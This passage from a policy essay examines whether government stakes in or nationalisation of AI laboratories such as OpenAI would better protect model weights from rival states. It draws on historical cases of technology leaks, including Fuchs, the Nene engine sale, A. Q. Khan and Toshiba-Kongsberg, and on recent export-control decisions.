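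With *monitoring of use*, a seller judges customers by what they do. An AI company can search the requests it receives for patterns of distillation or a cyberattack, whatever nationality the customer claims. This also works against an American front company, which would pass every test described so far. But the AI company usually needs many requests to recognise a pattern, and by then the customer has the answers. Some businesses also refuse to let a supplier read their confidential material. The published numbers of suspicious exchanges include only campaigns that companies detected, so they are little help in estimating how many were missed.

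A data-centre operator knows much less about its customers' work than an AI company does. It can measure electricity use, network traffic and how long the chips run, but it normally can't see which model a customer is training or for whom. It therefore has to rely mostly on knowing who is renting the chips, while an AI company can learn more from a customer's requests than from their passport.

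## Would a government stake or nationalisation reduce the risk?

A government that doubts an AI company's checks on its customers and staff could buy shares in the company or take it over. President Trump told TIME magazine in September that he would not nationalise the leading American laboratories, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

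### What each form of state ownership allows

State ownership can range from a few non-voting shares to a laboratory that the government runs. Officials' power to make decisions, and therefore to stop particular transfers, depends on the form of ownership.

| Form | What the government can do | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake without votes | Collect dividends and sell the shares | Almost nothing |
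| Golden share | Veto named decisions | A sale of the company, a move abroad or the release of weights, if the veto covers them |
| Board seat | Read board papers, question managers, vote | Little alone, but it may give early warning of a risky deal or weak security |
| Majority of the votes | Replace the directors and managers | Foreign purchase, investors' access, risky sales and publication |
| State-run project | Choose the staff, buildings, networks and users | The same, plus distillation by the public and some theft |

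The American government's stake in the chip maker Intel is close to the first form. In August 2025 the government acquired about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. It received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Intel's announcement said it would have no governance or information rights either. The government can vote its shares, but it agreed to vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. It can buy another 5% at a fixed price only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business.

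Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, after a senator questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies. The published terms mention neither those investments nor who may see Intel's designs. Intel's special security duties for chips it makes for the Pentagon come from a contract under the Secure Enclave programme, and would apply even if the government owned no shares.

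The government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it more power but no part of the profits. Washington demanded the share in June 2025 as a condition for letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The company now needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, register abroad, transfer production or jobs out of the country, or cut Nippon Steel's promised investment. The government can also object to some plant closures. U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials reportedly invoked these rights in September 2025.

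A golden share in an AI company could give a government a veto over licensing the weights, publishing them or training models abroad. It would only work for decisions that managers have to submit for approval. It would not stop theft, the departure of engineers, or distillation by customers, whose individual purchases no board reviews. A government can also impose such vetoes by law without owning any shares, as Italy did at Pirelli.

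China calls its version *special management shares*. In 2013 the Communist Party proposed testing them at state media companies, and state-backed investors have since bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of several internet companies, including the ByteDance subsidiary that runs Douyin. In 2020 one of these investors paid about 10.7 million yuan, or $1.5 million, for 1% of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo. Weibo discloses that the investor can veto certain decisions about content and future financing. No ordinary investor could buy such rights at that price, so the influence comes from the state's authority over the company rather than from the shares.

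The known purpose of these shares is to control news and video. A director with a veto over content could perhaps stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but no public case of this exists. Beijing blocked the sale of Manus through an investment review.

A government stake also changes how other countries see a company. Intel warned its investors in August 2025 that American state ownership could harm its foreign business, which brought in 76% of its revenue. An American government stake in OpenAI could likewise make other countries distrust it.

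### The proposed 5% stake in OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea of a public stake in the company with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported early talks about a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. Anthropic, Google and Meta might give up stakes of the same size.

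*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) describes a fund similar to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. Altman argued that the public would share in the profits from AI. OpenAI also had a political motive, since the White House had just asked it to limit the release of its next model and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

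Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that industry supporters of a government stake had 1 to 5% in mind, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax that the leading AI companies would pay in stock. A stake that large could give the government control if the shares carried votes. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the 5% stake OpenAI could offer would carry votes, or who would hold it. People familiar with the talks told the Financial Times that a deal might need an act of Congress.

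By early December neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described OpenAI's offer as something Altman had discussed in July. OpenAI's shares have risen in value since then. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that a November funding round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, which would make 5% worth $62.5 billion.

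None of the reported terms concerns security. A 5% stake would not by itself require OpenAI to vet engineers, isolate servers or refuse customers, and the fund would have no particular reason to ask who can copy the weights. The public can also receive a share of the profits without the government owning any stock. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* mentions Anthropic's rival idea of a "digital dividend", which the government would pay to Americans from taxes on AI companies.

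A stake might even make officials less careful. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, and points out that the government would have a financial incentive to help such a company grow. Much of that growth would come from foreign customers, so an official who restricted a model's sales abroad would reduce the value of the public's shares. Theft of the weights would reduce it too, but the government already has a much stronger reason to prevent theft, which is to keep the model's capabilities from rival states.

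### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for state control in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AI systems able to do an AI researcher's job were plausible by 2027, and that their weights and training methods would be among America's most important military secrets. He argued that no start-up could protect such secrets from Chinese intelligence, so the government would have to take charge by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily under government direction, rather than be nationalised in the ordinary sense, and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general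 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Better vetting and counter-intelligence are the most persuasive part of this argument. A company can check an applicant's references, but intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service has approached the applicant's brother. Staff who leak classified information risk prison even if they haven't stolen a document. Google took more than a year and a half to notice Linwei Ding's uploads, and an agency that monitored him as closely as it monitors its own staff might have noticed sooner.

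The government can provide all of this without owning a company. Around 10,000 private American companies hold security clearances and do classified work under contract. Security agencies could also help a private laboratory reach RAND's highest security level.

The executive order on classification usually prevents officials from classifying a private laboratory's training methods, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. Nationalisation would change that, but so would a government contract to develop the model. Congress could also pass a statute, as it did for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret as soon as someone writes it down, even if that person works for a private company.

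Another argument is that a state laboratory has no commercial reason to sell access to its models or publish them. Data-centre security does not stop outsiders from distilling a model, but restricting its use to cleared officials would. A government can forbid sales without owning the company, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June, but the company then loses the income that pays for its research. Interfax-Ukraine reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI therefore spent about $21 billion in three months, excluding the shares it gives its staff. Without customers it would need fewer chips, but someone would still have to pay most of its other costs.

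The government could be the one that pays, as a customer. It already pays private firms to build fighter aircraft that they may not offer freely abroad. Doing the same with an AI laboratory would be very expensive, and the public would lose access to the model, as Americans did during the June order. State ownership doesn't reduce this cost, but moves the losses to the government's own accounts.

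Supporters also want one chain of command. Officials can stop a private company quickly, as the June order showed, but its daily choices are harder for them to influence. Managers decide every week whether to delay an experiment to follow inconvenient access rules, and competition encourages them to choose speed. An inspector who visits twice a year will miss most of these decisions. A state-run project could put the person responsible for security above the person responsible for research, although it might be just as hurried if the president wanted to beat China. Of the arguments for state control, this one depends most on who runs the laboratory, but a contract could also place a government security officer inside a private laboratory.

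### Control without a takeover

Some researchers expect the government to gain most of this control gradually. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called the process "soft nationalization" in a 2024 essay. They argued that Washington could combine regulation, contracts, security requirements and oversight until it directed the work that mattered for national security, without having to seize the laboratories or take their shares out of private hands.

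The June order to Anthropic and the company's later promises to officials fit this prediction. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that covers internal controls and outside audits. Officials may also influence who runs a company. Mint reports that the board of Nvidia, in which the government owns no stake, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. It also reports that the White House had allegedly lobbied hard for his return.

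Soft nationalisation is weaker when a company resists, because the company can leave a voluntary agreement or challenge an order in court. But a formal takeover would also meet legal resistance. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. For OpenAI alone, compensation could be about $1.25 trillion at its latest valuation, more than the United States spends on defence in a year.

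### One target or several

The most detailed examination of a government project's security is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought published and describes as a rough note. It compares several competing projects with a single one that combines all Western work on AGI. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to protect, more money, and closer ties to the government's best security experts.

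Forethought doubts that this would settle the question. Some of the things an attacker can exploit, such as employees and buildings, increase with a project's size. If the project grew larger than the separate companies would have been combined, it might have more weak points than they would. It would also be a more attractive target, so China might attack harder and earlier, before the project had finished building its defences.

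An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.90³, or 27.1%. Now suppose the government merges them into one project with better security, but the rival also tries harder, so the project's chance is 15%. The merger then looks like a large improvement.

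But the government could also have left the companies separate and made each improve its security. If that halved each company's chance of a loss to 5%, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, slightly lower than for the merged project. The loss could also be smaller, because a thief who breaks into one of three companies may get only the second-best model and one set of methods, while the merged project would keep everything in one place.

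Forethought therefore considers mandatory security standards or direct government help as alternatives to a merger. It thinks companies would meet very strict standards if they could not otherwise sell their products. It admits that its writers are not security experts and that several laboratories may prove impossible to protect well enough, which would make the case for a single project much stronger.

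Its most useful point about rival states is that the value of stronger defences depends on the attacker. They keep out criminals and small states, which have limited resources. China has large resources and would have more reason than anyone to steal from a project meant to beat it. A merger may therefore do more to stop the weights from spreading to many countries than to keep them from China.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a stronger version of this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that China would see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for dominance and respond with espionage and sabotage, and that a huge project would be impossible to hide. Nobody can test this prediction about Chinese leaders before such a project exists. China already has good reasons to spy on private laboratories, so the increase in espionage might be small.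 But the project's size and purpose would provoke Beijing, rather than its ownership, and a private consortium with the same budget and military aim could alarm it just as much.

Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Some of its proposed remedies would create new security problems. For example, it suggests that a leading laboratory might have to sell other companies the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Each buyer would then have a copy to protect. A government that centralises AI for secrecy may have to give up some of that secrecy to keep the project from becoming too powerful.

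### Foreign researchers

A state-run project would probably exclude many of the people who now build American models. The United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. Some of those educated in China have since become American citizens, but many would need an exception to keep doing this work.

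Losing researchers could cause the kind of transfer that nationalisation was meant to prevent, because a researcher who loses a job in California may take one in Beijing. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. He left for China five years later and later led its missile programme.

How many people leave depends on the access rules, and a government could cause the same departures by imposing badly written rules on a company it does not own. The June order to Anthropic, for example, at first covered the company's own foreign staff. Conversely, a state project could vet foreign researchers individually and give each of them access to only part of the work.

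### A government may trade the technology itself

State control protects a capability only as long as the state wants to keep it. Governments have other aims, including trade, revenue and better relations with the rival. The Dutch government gave up its control of Nexperia to ease relations with China, and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same reason.

Sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from the generation before Blackwell, are a larger test. American rules had kept the chip out of China, but Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales there and that the United States would receive 25% of the money. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began deciding case by case.

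The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the results in November. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD.

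All four companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, and their 272,000 chips make up about 31% of the total. However, Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent, whose share was about 17%, was formally on the list when officials approved the licences. The same article shows that officials refused much of what was requested, since Alibaba had asked for roughly 950,000 chips.

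Far fewer chips arrived than the department had approved. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, by May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". Beijing also had to permit the purchases, and Nvidia's sales began only after it did. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it stopped shipping them.

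At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 chips. If one company ran them all in a single cluster at 40% of peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's proposed export controls, in about five weeks. In practice, several buyers shared the chips. The government's 25% share of the $2.4 billion in revenue would be about $600 million, a small sum for the US Treasury.

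Officials can defend the sales on security grounds, because a Chinese company that buys American chips still depends on American supplies and gives less business to Huawei, which makes competing chips. The department also argues that the January rule added strict conditions. Critics think China's gain in computing power matters more. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy such chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

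Other evidence suggests that officials weighed more than security. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed a bill to restrict chip exports. ArcaMax reports that he endorsed a post arguing that the bill would weaken Trump's ability to position the United States favourably against China. On that view, export controls are useful partly because the president can relax them in exchange for something else.

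The H200 case shows that officials who regard AI as a contest with China may still approve large sales to Chinese companies. It doesn't show that a government would give away the weights of its own best model, because the H200 is a private company's chip. When a private company owns the technology, a lawful sale needs the consent of both the company and the government. Nvidia stopped its shipments although it still had licences. Its consent was a weak safeguard because Huang had lobbied for the sales, but another company might refuse. A state-owned laboratory would have no independent owner who could refuse a sale.

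A law could limit the government's freedom to trade, whoever owns the company. In January the House committee voted 42 to 2 for a chip export bill (Roll Call, 2026). Senators from both parties have proposed the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). That proposal concerns chips, but Congress could require the same review before a president lets a rival state use a government laboratory's models.

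## Did state-owned technology companies leak less in the past?

Supporters of a state AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the American government's programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The government owned the laboratories and factories, yet Soviet intelligence obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. This loss and three later ones give a rough test of whether state ownership protects a technology. The later losses involved a British sale of jet engines, a European uranium enrichment company, and an illegal export made jointly by a Norwegian state firm and a Japanese private firm.

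### Klaus Fuchs and the Manhattan Project

The US Army took over the bomb programme in 1942 and spent about $2 billion on it. Contractors did much of the work. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium factory. The Army guarded the sites, censored the scientists' letters and tried to let people know only what their task required.

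Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He began passing information to the Soviet Union in 1941, while working on Britain's bomb research. The British government sent him to New York at the end of 1943, and he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, two months before the United States dropped one on Nagasaki.

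MI5, the British security service, had received a report in 1934 of his Communist past but cleared him for secret work. The Americans accepted the British assurance and did not vet him themselves. They identified him only in 1949, from decoded Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely copied the American design. In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months, and many historians put the gain at one to two years. Fuchs's share of that gain is uncertain, because other spies at Los Alamos also supplied information and Soviet scientists still had to find enough uranium.

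A private owner of the Manhattan Project would probably have lost the same secret. It would have needed the same rare specialists and been even less able to check a foreign physicist's political past. State control gave the project guards and censors that a company could hardly have imposed in peacetime, and neither Germany nor Japan is known to have obtained the bomb's design. But the Army could give a contractor's laboratory the same protection, and largely did.

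The government also published some of the project's knowledge itself. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released an official account of the physics and the main production methods, known as the Smyth Report. The Smyth Report left out the bomb's design but revealed to other countries which production methods had worked, and a Russian translation soon appeared.

### The Nene engines

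In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce, then a private company, sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, so the Soviets did not need spies to get them. Rolls-Royce's Nene was among the most powerful jet engines in the world, while Soviet factories were copying captured German engines, which wore out quickly.

Clement Attlee's Labour government wanted exports and better relations with Moscow. Stafford Cripps, the minister responsible for trade, supported the sale of Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union. A common figure is 25 Nenes and 30 of the smaller Derwents, delivered in 1946 and 1947, but some histories give 40 Nenes. Accounts also differ on whether Britain licensed the Soviets to manufacture the engines. Rolls-Royce later tried to collect licence fees and failed.

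Soviet engineers took the engines apart and drew every piece in metric units. They copied the Derwent's shape fairly quickly but struggled to find a substitute for its heat-resistant nickel alloy. They first tested a copy on 31 December 1947, and its combustion chambers cracked because the fuel burned unevenly. The MiG-15 fighter had first flown the day before. Soviet factories built more than 13,000 MiG-15s, powered by copies and improved versions of the Nene.

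The MiG-15 appeared over Korea in November 1950 and outclassed the straight-winged jets that the United States and its allies were flying there. Many of the US Navy's Panthers, which were among these jets, had Nene engines too, built under licence by the American company Pratt & Whitney. The Soviet advantage therefore owed much to the MiG's swept wings as well as to its engine. Soviet designers would probably have built a comparable engine without the Nene sale, though nobody can say how much later.

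Cripps and his colleagues would have had the same power over the sale if the state had owned Rolls-Royce. As a private company, Rolls-Royce could have refused to sell, but it was willing.

### A. Q. Khan and URENCO

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up URENCO in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. State-controlled companies held the British and Dutch thirds, and German industrial companies held the rest. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so the three governments kept the designs secret.

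Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, in 1972. FDO belonged to the private Dutch group VMF-Stork and worked as a subcontractor on the centrifuges. In late 1974, Khan spent about two weeks at URENCO's plant at Almelo, helping to translate German documents on a newer centrifuge. Like Linwei Ding at Google, he had access through his job.

Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, later told investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. FDO moved Khan to other work that autumn after he aroused suspicion. Khan travelled to Pakistan in December and did not return to his job. Veerman warned his superiors and later lost his own job. The Dutch whistleblower authority recognised his role in 2020.

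The Dutch authorities had trouble establishing exactly what Khan took. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, a government working group could not prove beyond doubt that he had deliberately kept secret data or given them to a foreign power, but it thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained the data through him. In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because of a mistake in serving the summons.

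The public report was also incomplete. openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* notes that parliament received an adapted version in 1980 and that ministries released the original only in December 2005. According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, the original recorded that Khan had access to an advanced design called 4-M, as well as the three older models that experts already believed he had taken. Some parts of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge resemble those of 4-M. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* lists official papers that include a summary of FDO's own business with Pakistan and an investigation into how the Amsterdam court lost Khan's criminal file.

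Dutch politicians spoke more plainly by 2006, when a member named Dubbelboer said in a parliamentary debate that it was a fact that Khan had taken secret centrifuge information to Pakistan (Tweede Kamer, *Affaire-Khan*, 2006). Khan ran a laboratory at Kahuta that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which the country tested in 1998. Kernenergie in Nederland recounts that in February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. The access he had as an engineer in Amsterdam thus helped at least one country build a bomb and several others start enrichment programmes.

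URENCO shared the blame with its private subcontractor, FDO, because URENCO had let Khan into its own plant and given him documents. But in December 1979 a British MP, Ray Whitney, stressed in the House of Commons that Khan "was never employed by Urenco" and blamed the Dutch authorities (Hansard (1979)). If the Dutch state had owned FDO, it would still have had to decide whether to clear Khan and whether to listen to Veerman, and state officials had already failed at both.

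Owning a third of URENCO did little to help the British government either. Hansard (1980) records that an MP asked why the Dutch had told Britain of the breach only four years after learning of it. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, answered that the Dutch inquiry was examining how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities. The remedies that followed dealt with exports rather than ownership. According to Hansard, the Dutch planned a new list of nuclear exports and, for the first time, an entry for documents about the listed technology.

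Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch minister of economic affairs in 1975, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could watch him. The claim is disputed, and no published document confirms it. If it is true, Dutch officials knowingly accepted a risk to a technology that their state partly owned.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee in Paris called Cocom to agree on lists of goods to keep from Communist countries. The committee had no treaty and could not punish anyone, so each government enforced the lists itself. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), a Soviet trade organisation found a way around the lists in 1980 through a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. The firm approached Toshiba Machine, a private company about half owned by Toshiba Corporation.

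Five contracts followed in 1981. Toshiba Machine supplied four machines for milling propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided them, selling through its trading company. The machines had nine *axes*, or independent ways to move or turn the tool and the metal, which was enough to cut the complicated curves of a large propeller blade. Cocom prohibited the sale of machines with three or more axes.

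Both companies told their governments that the equipment had two axes and was meant for a civilian plant in Leningrad. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the machines went to the Baltic shipyard there instead, and that two were in place by December 1983. The four machines cost $17.4 million. Toshiba Machine then sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for $10.7 million.

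The buyers also got training and support, which a spy who photographs a blueprint can rarely provide to the same extent. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the nine-axis machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. The contracts included spare parts and five years of service.

The Toshiba-Kongsberg case allows the closest comparison between a state firm and a private one, because the buyer, the equipment and the lie were the same for both. Norway owned Kongsberg, but the company's managers deceived the Norwegian government just as the managers of privately owned Toshiba Machine deceived the Japanese government. Ownership gave Norway's licensing officials, who numbered only six according to Wrubel, no better information about the deal.

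Kongsberg's sales also extended well beyond this one deal. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* describes an October 1987 Norwegian police report, which found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Much of the machinery ended up in military plants. Kongsberg made a component that many manufacturers needed, so it would be involved in more deals than any of them, and its record does not show that state firms were worse than private ones.

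Neither private nor state ownership led to an open investigation. A law firm hired by Toshiba Corporation found that people at Toshiba Machine had burned records and silenced whistleblowers, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. In Norway, trade ministry officials destroyed important documents about the sales, and King's College London adds that Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to look further. Kongsberg's reputation also protected it in Washington, where a senior Pentagon official at first insisted that he knew the company and that it was clean, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's personal account.

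Norway nevertheless admitted the violation before Japan did. According to the CIA analyst's chronology, Norway was investigating seriously by February or March 1987, while Japan denied everything until at least May. Norway then closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged three Kongsberg officials. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, and the chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned. State ownership may have made it easier for Norway to act once it had decided to, because it could shut down part of its own firm. But Norway also depended on the United States for its defence and had a missile contract with the US Navy to protect, so its quick admission might have had little to do with owning Kongsberg.

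### How much quieter did the machines make Soviet submarines?

A propeller makes noise when its blades cause pressure changes in the water and when they cut through the hull's wake. More precise blades can reduce both effects. John Walker, an American sailor who sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union for years, revealed that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers.

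Estimates of the damage from the sale range from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official, cited by Wrubel, said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that catching up would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion. According to the CIA analyst, many people in the Defense Department used and leaked intelligence on the case to argue for large increases in spending on submarines. Japan disputed the American assessment.

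Some Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter before the machines arrived. The Victor III class entered service in the late 1970s, and *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), a history of the US Navy's efforts against Soviet submarines, dates the period of "acoustic parity" from 1980. The first two nine-axis machines were installed about three years later. A list attributed to the Norwegian police investigation also shows that French machines with Kongsberg controls went to the Baltic shipyard in 1975 and 1976 to make propellers. By 1987 American officials had changed their minds and believed that the five-axis machines made propellers for submarines, while the nine-axis machines made them for aircraft carriers.

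Some of the claims made at the time are hard to reconcile. Senator Jesse Helms said that the distance at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10. If sound spreads evenly in all directions and everything else stays the same, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a submarine would have to cut its sound power by a factor of 400 to reduce that distance twentyfold. But according to one estimate in Wrubel's article, the total improvement of the newest Soviet attack submarines was a factor of 100, which would reduce the distance only tenfold, and was among the advances the Soviet Union made on its own. This is only a rough check, because sound travels less simply in a real ocean.

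The machines probably still helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The first submarine of the very quiet Akula class entered service at the end of 1984, late enough to have benefited. *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*, a Naval Submarine League review of Coté's book, counts both Walker's spying and the Toshiba sale as major blows to the American effort. But submarines also become quieter when engineers mount the machinery on soft supports, improve the pumps and gears, or cover the hull with sound-absorbing tiles. No public evidence separates the effect of the milling machines from the effects of these changes.

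### Comparing the routes

The routes differ in how many people had to cooperate and in how long the home government took to notice.

| Case | Owner | Who had to cooperate | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | US government | One scientist and his contacts | About 8 years after he began spying |
| Nene engines | Private company | Ministers and the company | None, because the sale was open |
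| Khan | Private subcontractor of a mainly state-owned company | One engineer, perhaps with helpers | About 3 years after he was hired, as a suspicion |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | One private firm, one state firm | Managers at several firms | About 5 years after the contracts |

Fuchs and Khan each needed only a job that gave them access. An owner, whether state or private, could have stopped them by vetting them better, letting them see fewer documents or taking warnings seriously. In each case a government had approved the man's access or accepted another government's word for it. Using a subcontractor adds to the risk because the owner of the secret then depends on another organisation's management. URENCO could have reduced that risk by doing the work itself, though this would not have protected it against its own employees or visitors.

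A commercial sale needs more cooperation, since someone has to negotiate, produce false papers and ship the goods. State ownership might matter most here, because a state can order a company it owns to stop a sale, but the Norwegian government could only do this if it knew what Kongsberg was selling. A state firm also has to earn money, and its managers may see an illegal contract as a way to meet their targets.

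Ownership mattered least in the sale of the Nene, because the government wanted it. Better guards or more honest managers at Rolls-Royce would not have prevented it. Parliament or an ally might have stopped it by objecting in time, but the government did not need their consent.

### Why four cases give no rate

State ownership did not prevent large losses in these four cases. But they are not evidence of whether state-owned organisations leaked more or less often than private ones, since all four were included because something leaked. A fair comparison would also need to include organisations that lost nothing.

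A list of leaks can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 200 private firms and 20 state firms with valuable military technology, and that in ten years 10 private firms and 2 state firms lose some of it. Private firms then account for 10 of the 12 leaks, or 83%, even though only 5% of them leaked, compared with 10% of the state firms.

Undiscovered leaks can distort the result further. Suppose that 10% of the firms in each group leak, but investigators find 80% of the private firms' leaks and only 40% of the state firms', perhaps because officials protect companies their own ministry owns. The observed rates would be 8% and 4%, so state firms would appear to leak half as often. Successful secrecy can distort the result in the other direction, by hiding state organisations' successes. British government cryptographers invented a form of public-key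 encryption in the early 1970s, but the public learned of it only in 1997, so a historian writing in 1990 could not have counted it as a secret that a state organisation had kept.

No study appears to have properly compared leaks from state-owned and private technology companies. The closest source is a US Defense Department research centre's data on Americans who have spied since 1947. But the data cover individuals who were caught, not organisations that did or did not lose secrets, so they can't be used to calculate a leak rate for each type of owner. Wrubel cites an estimate that the Soviet Union illicitly obtained some 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s. To make the comparison, a researcher would have to trace a large sample of these items to their sources and find out who owned each source.

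Even then, the state and private groups might not be comparable. Governments tend to own the programmes that matter most to their armed forces, and rival states assign their best spies to those programmes. A higher rate of leaks from state projects could therefore reflect stronger attackers rather than worse protection. A good study would compare organisations with equally valuable secrets in the same country and period. Kongsberg and Toshiba come closer to this than the other cases, but they took part in the same scheme, so they provide only one observation.

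The old cases also differ from AI in the work a recipient still had to do. Soviet engineers had to develop a new alloy for the jet engine, and Pakistan had to buy or make thousands of precision centrifuge parts. These steps took years, which gave other governments time to notice and sometimes to interfere. Stolen model weights would give those governments far less time if the recipient already had enough chips. Stolen training methods are more like the centrifuge drawings.
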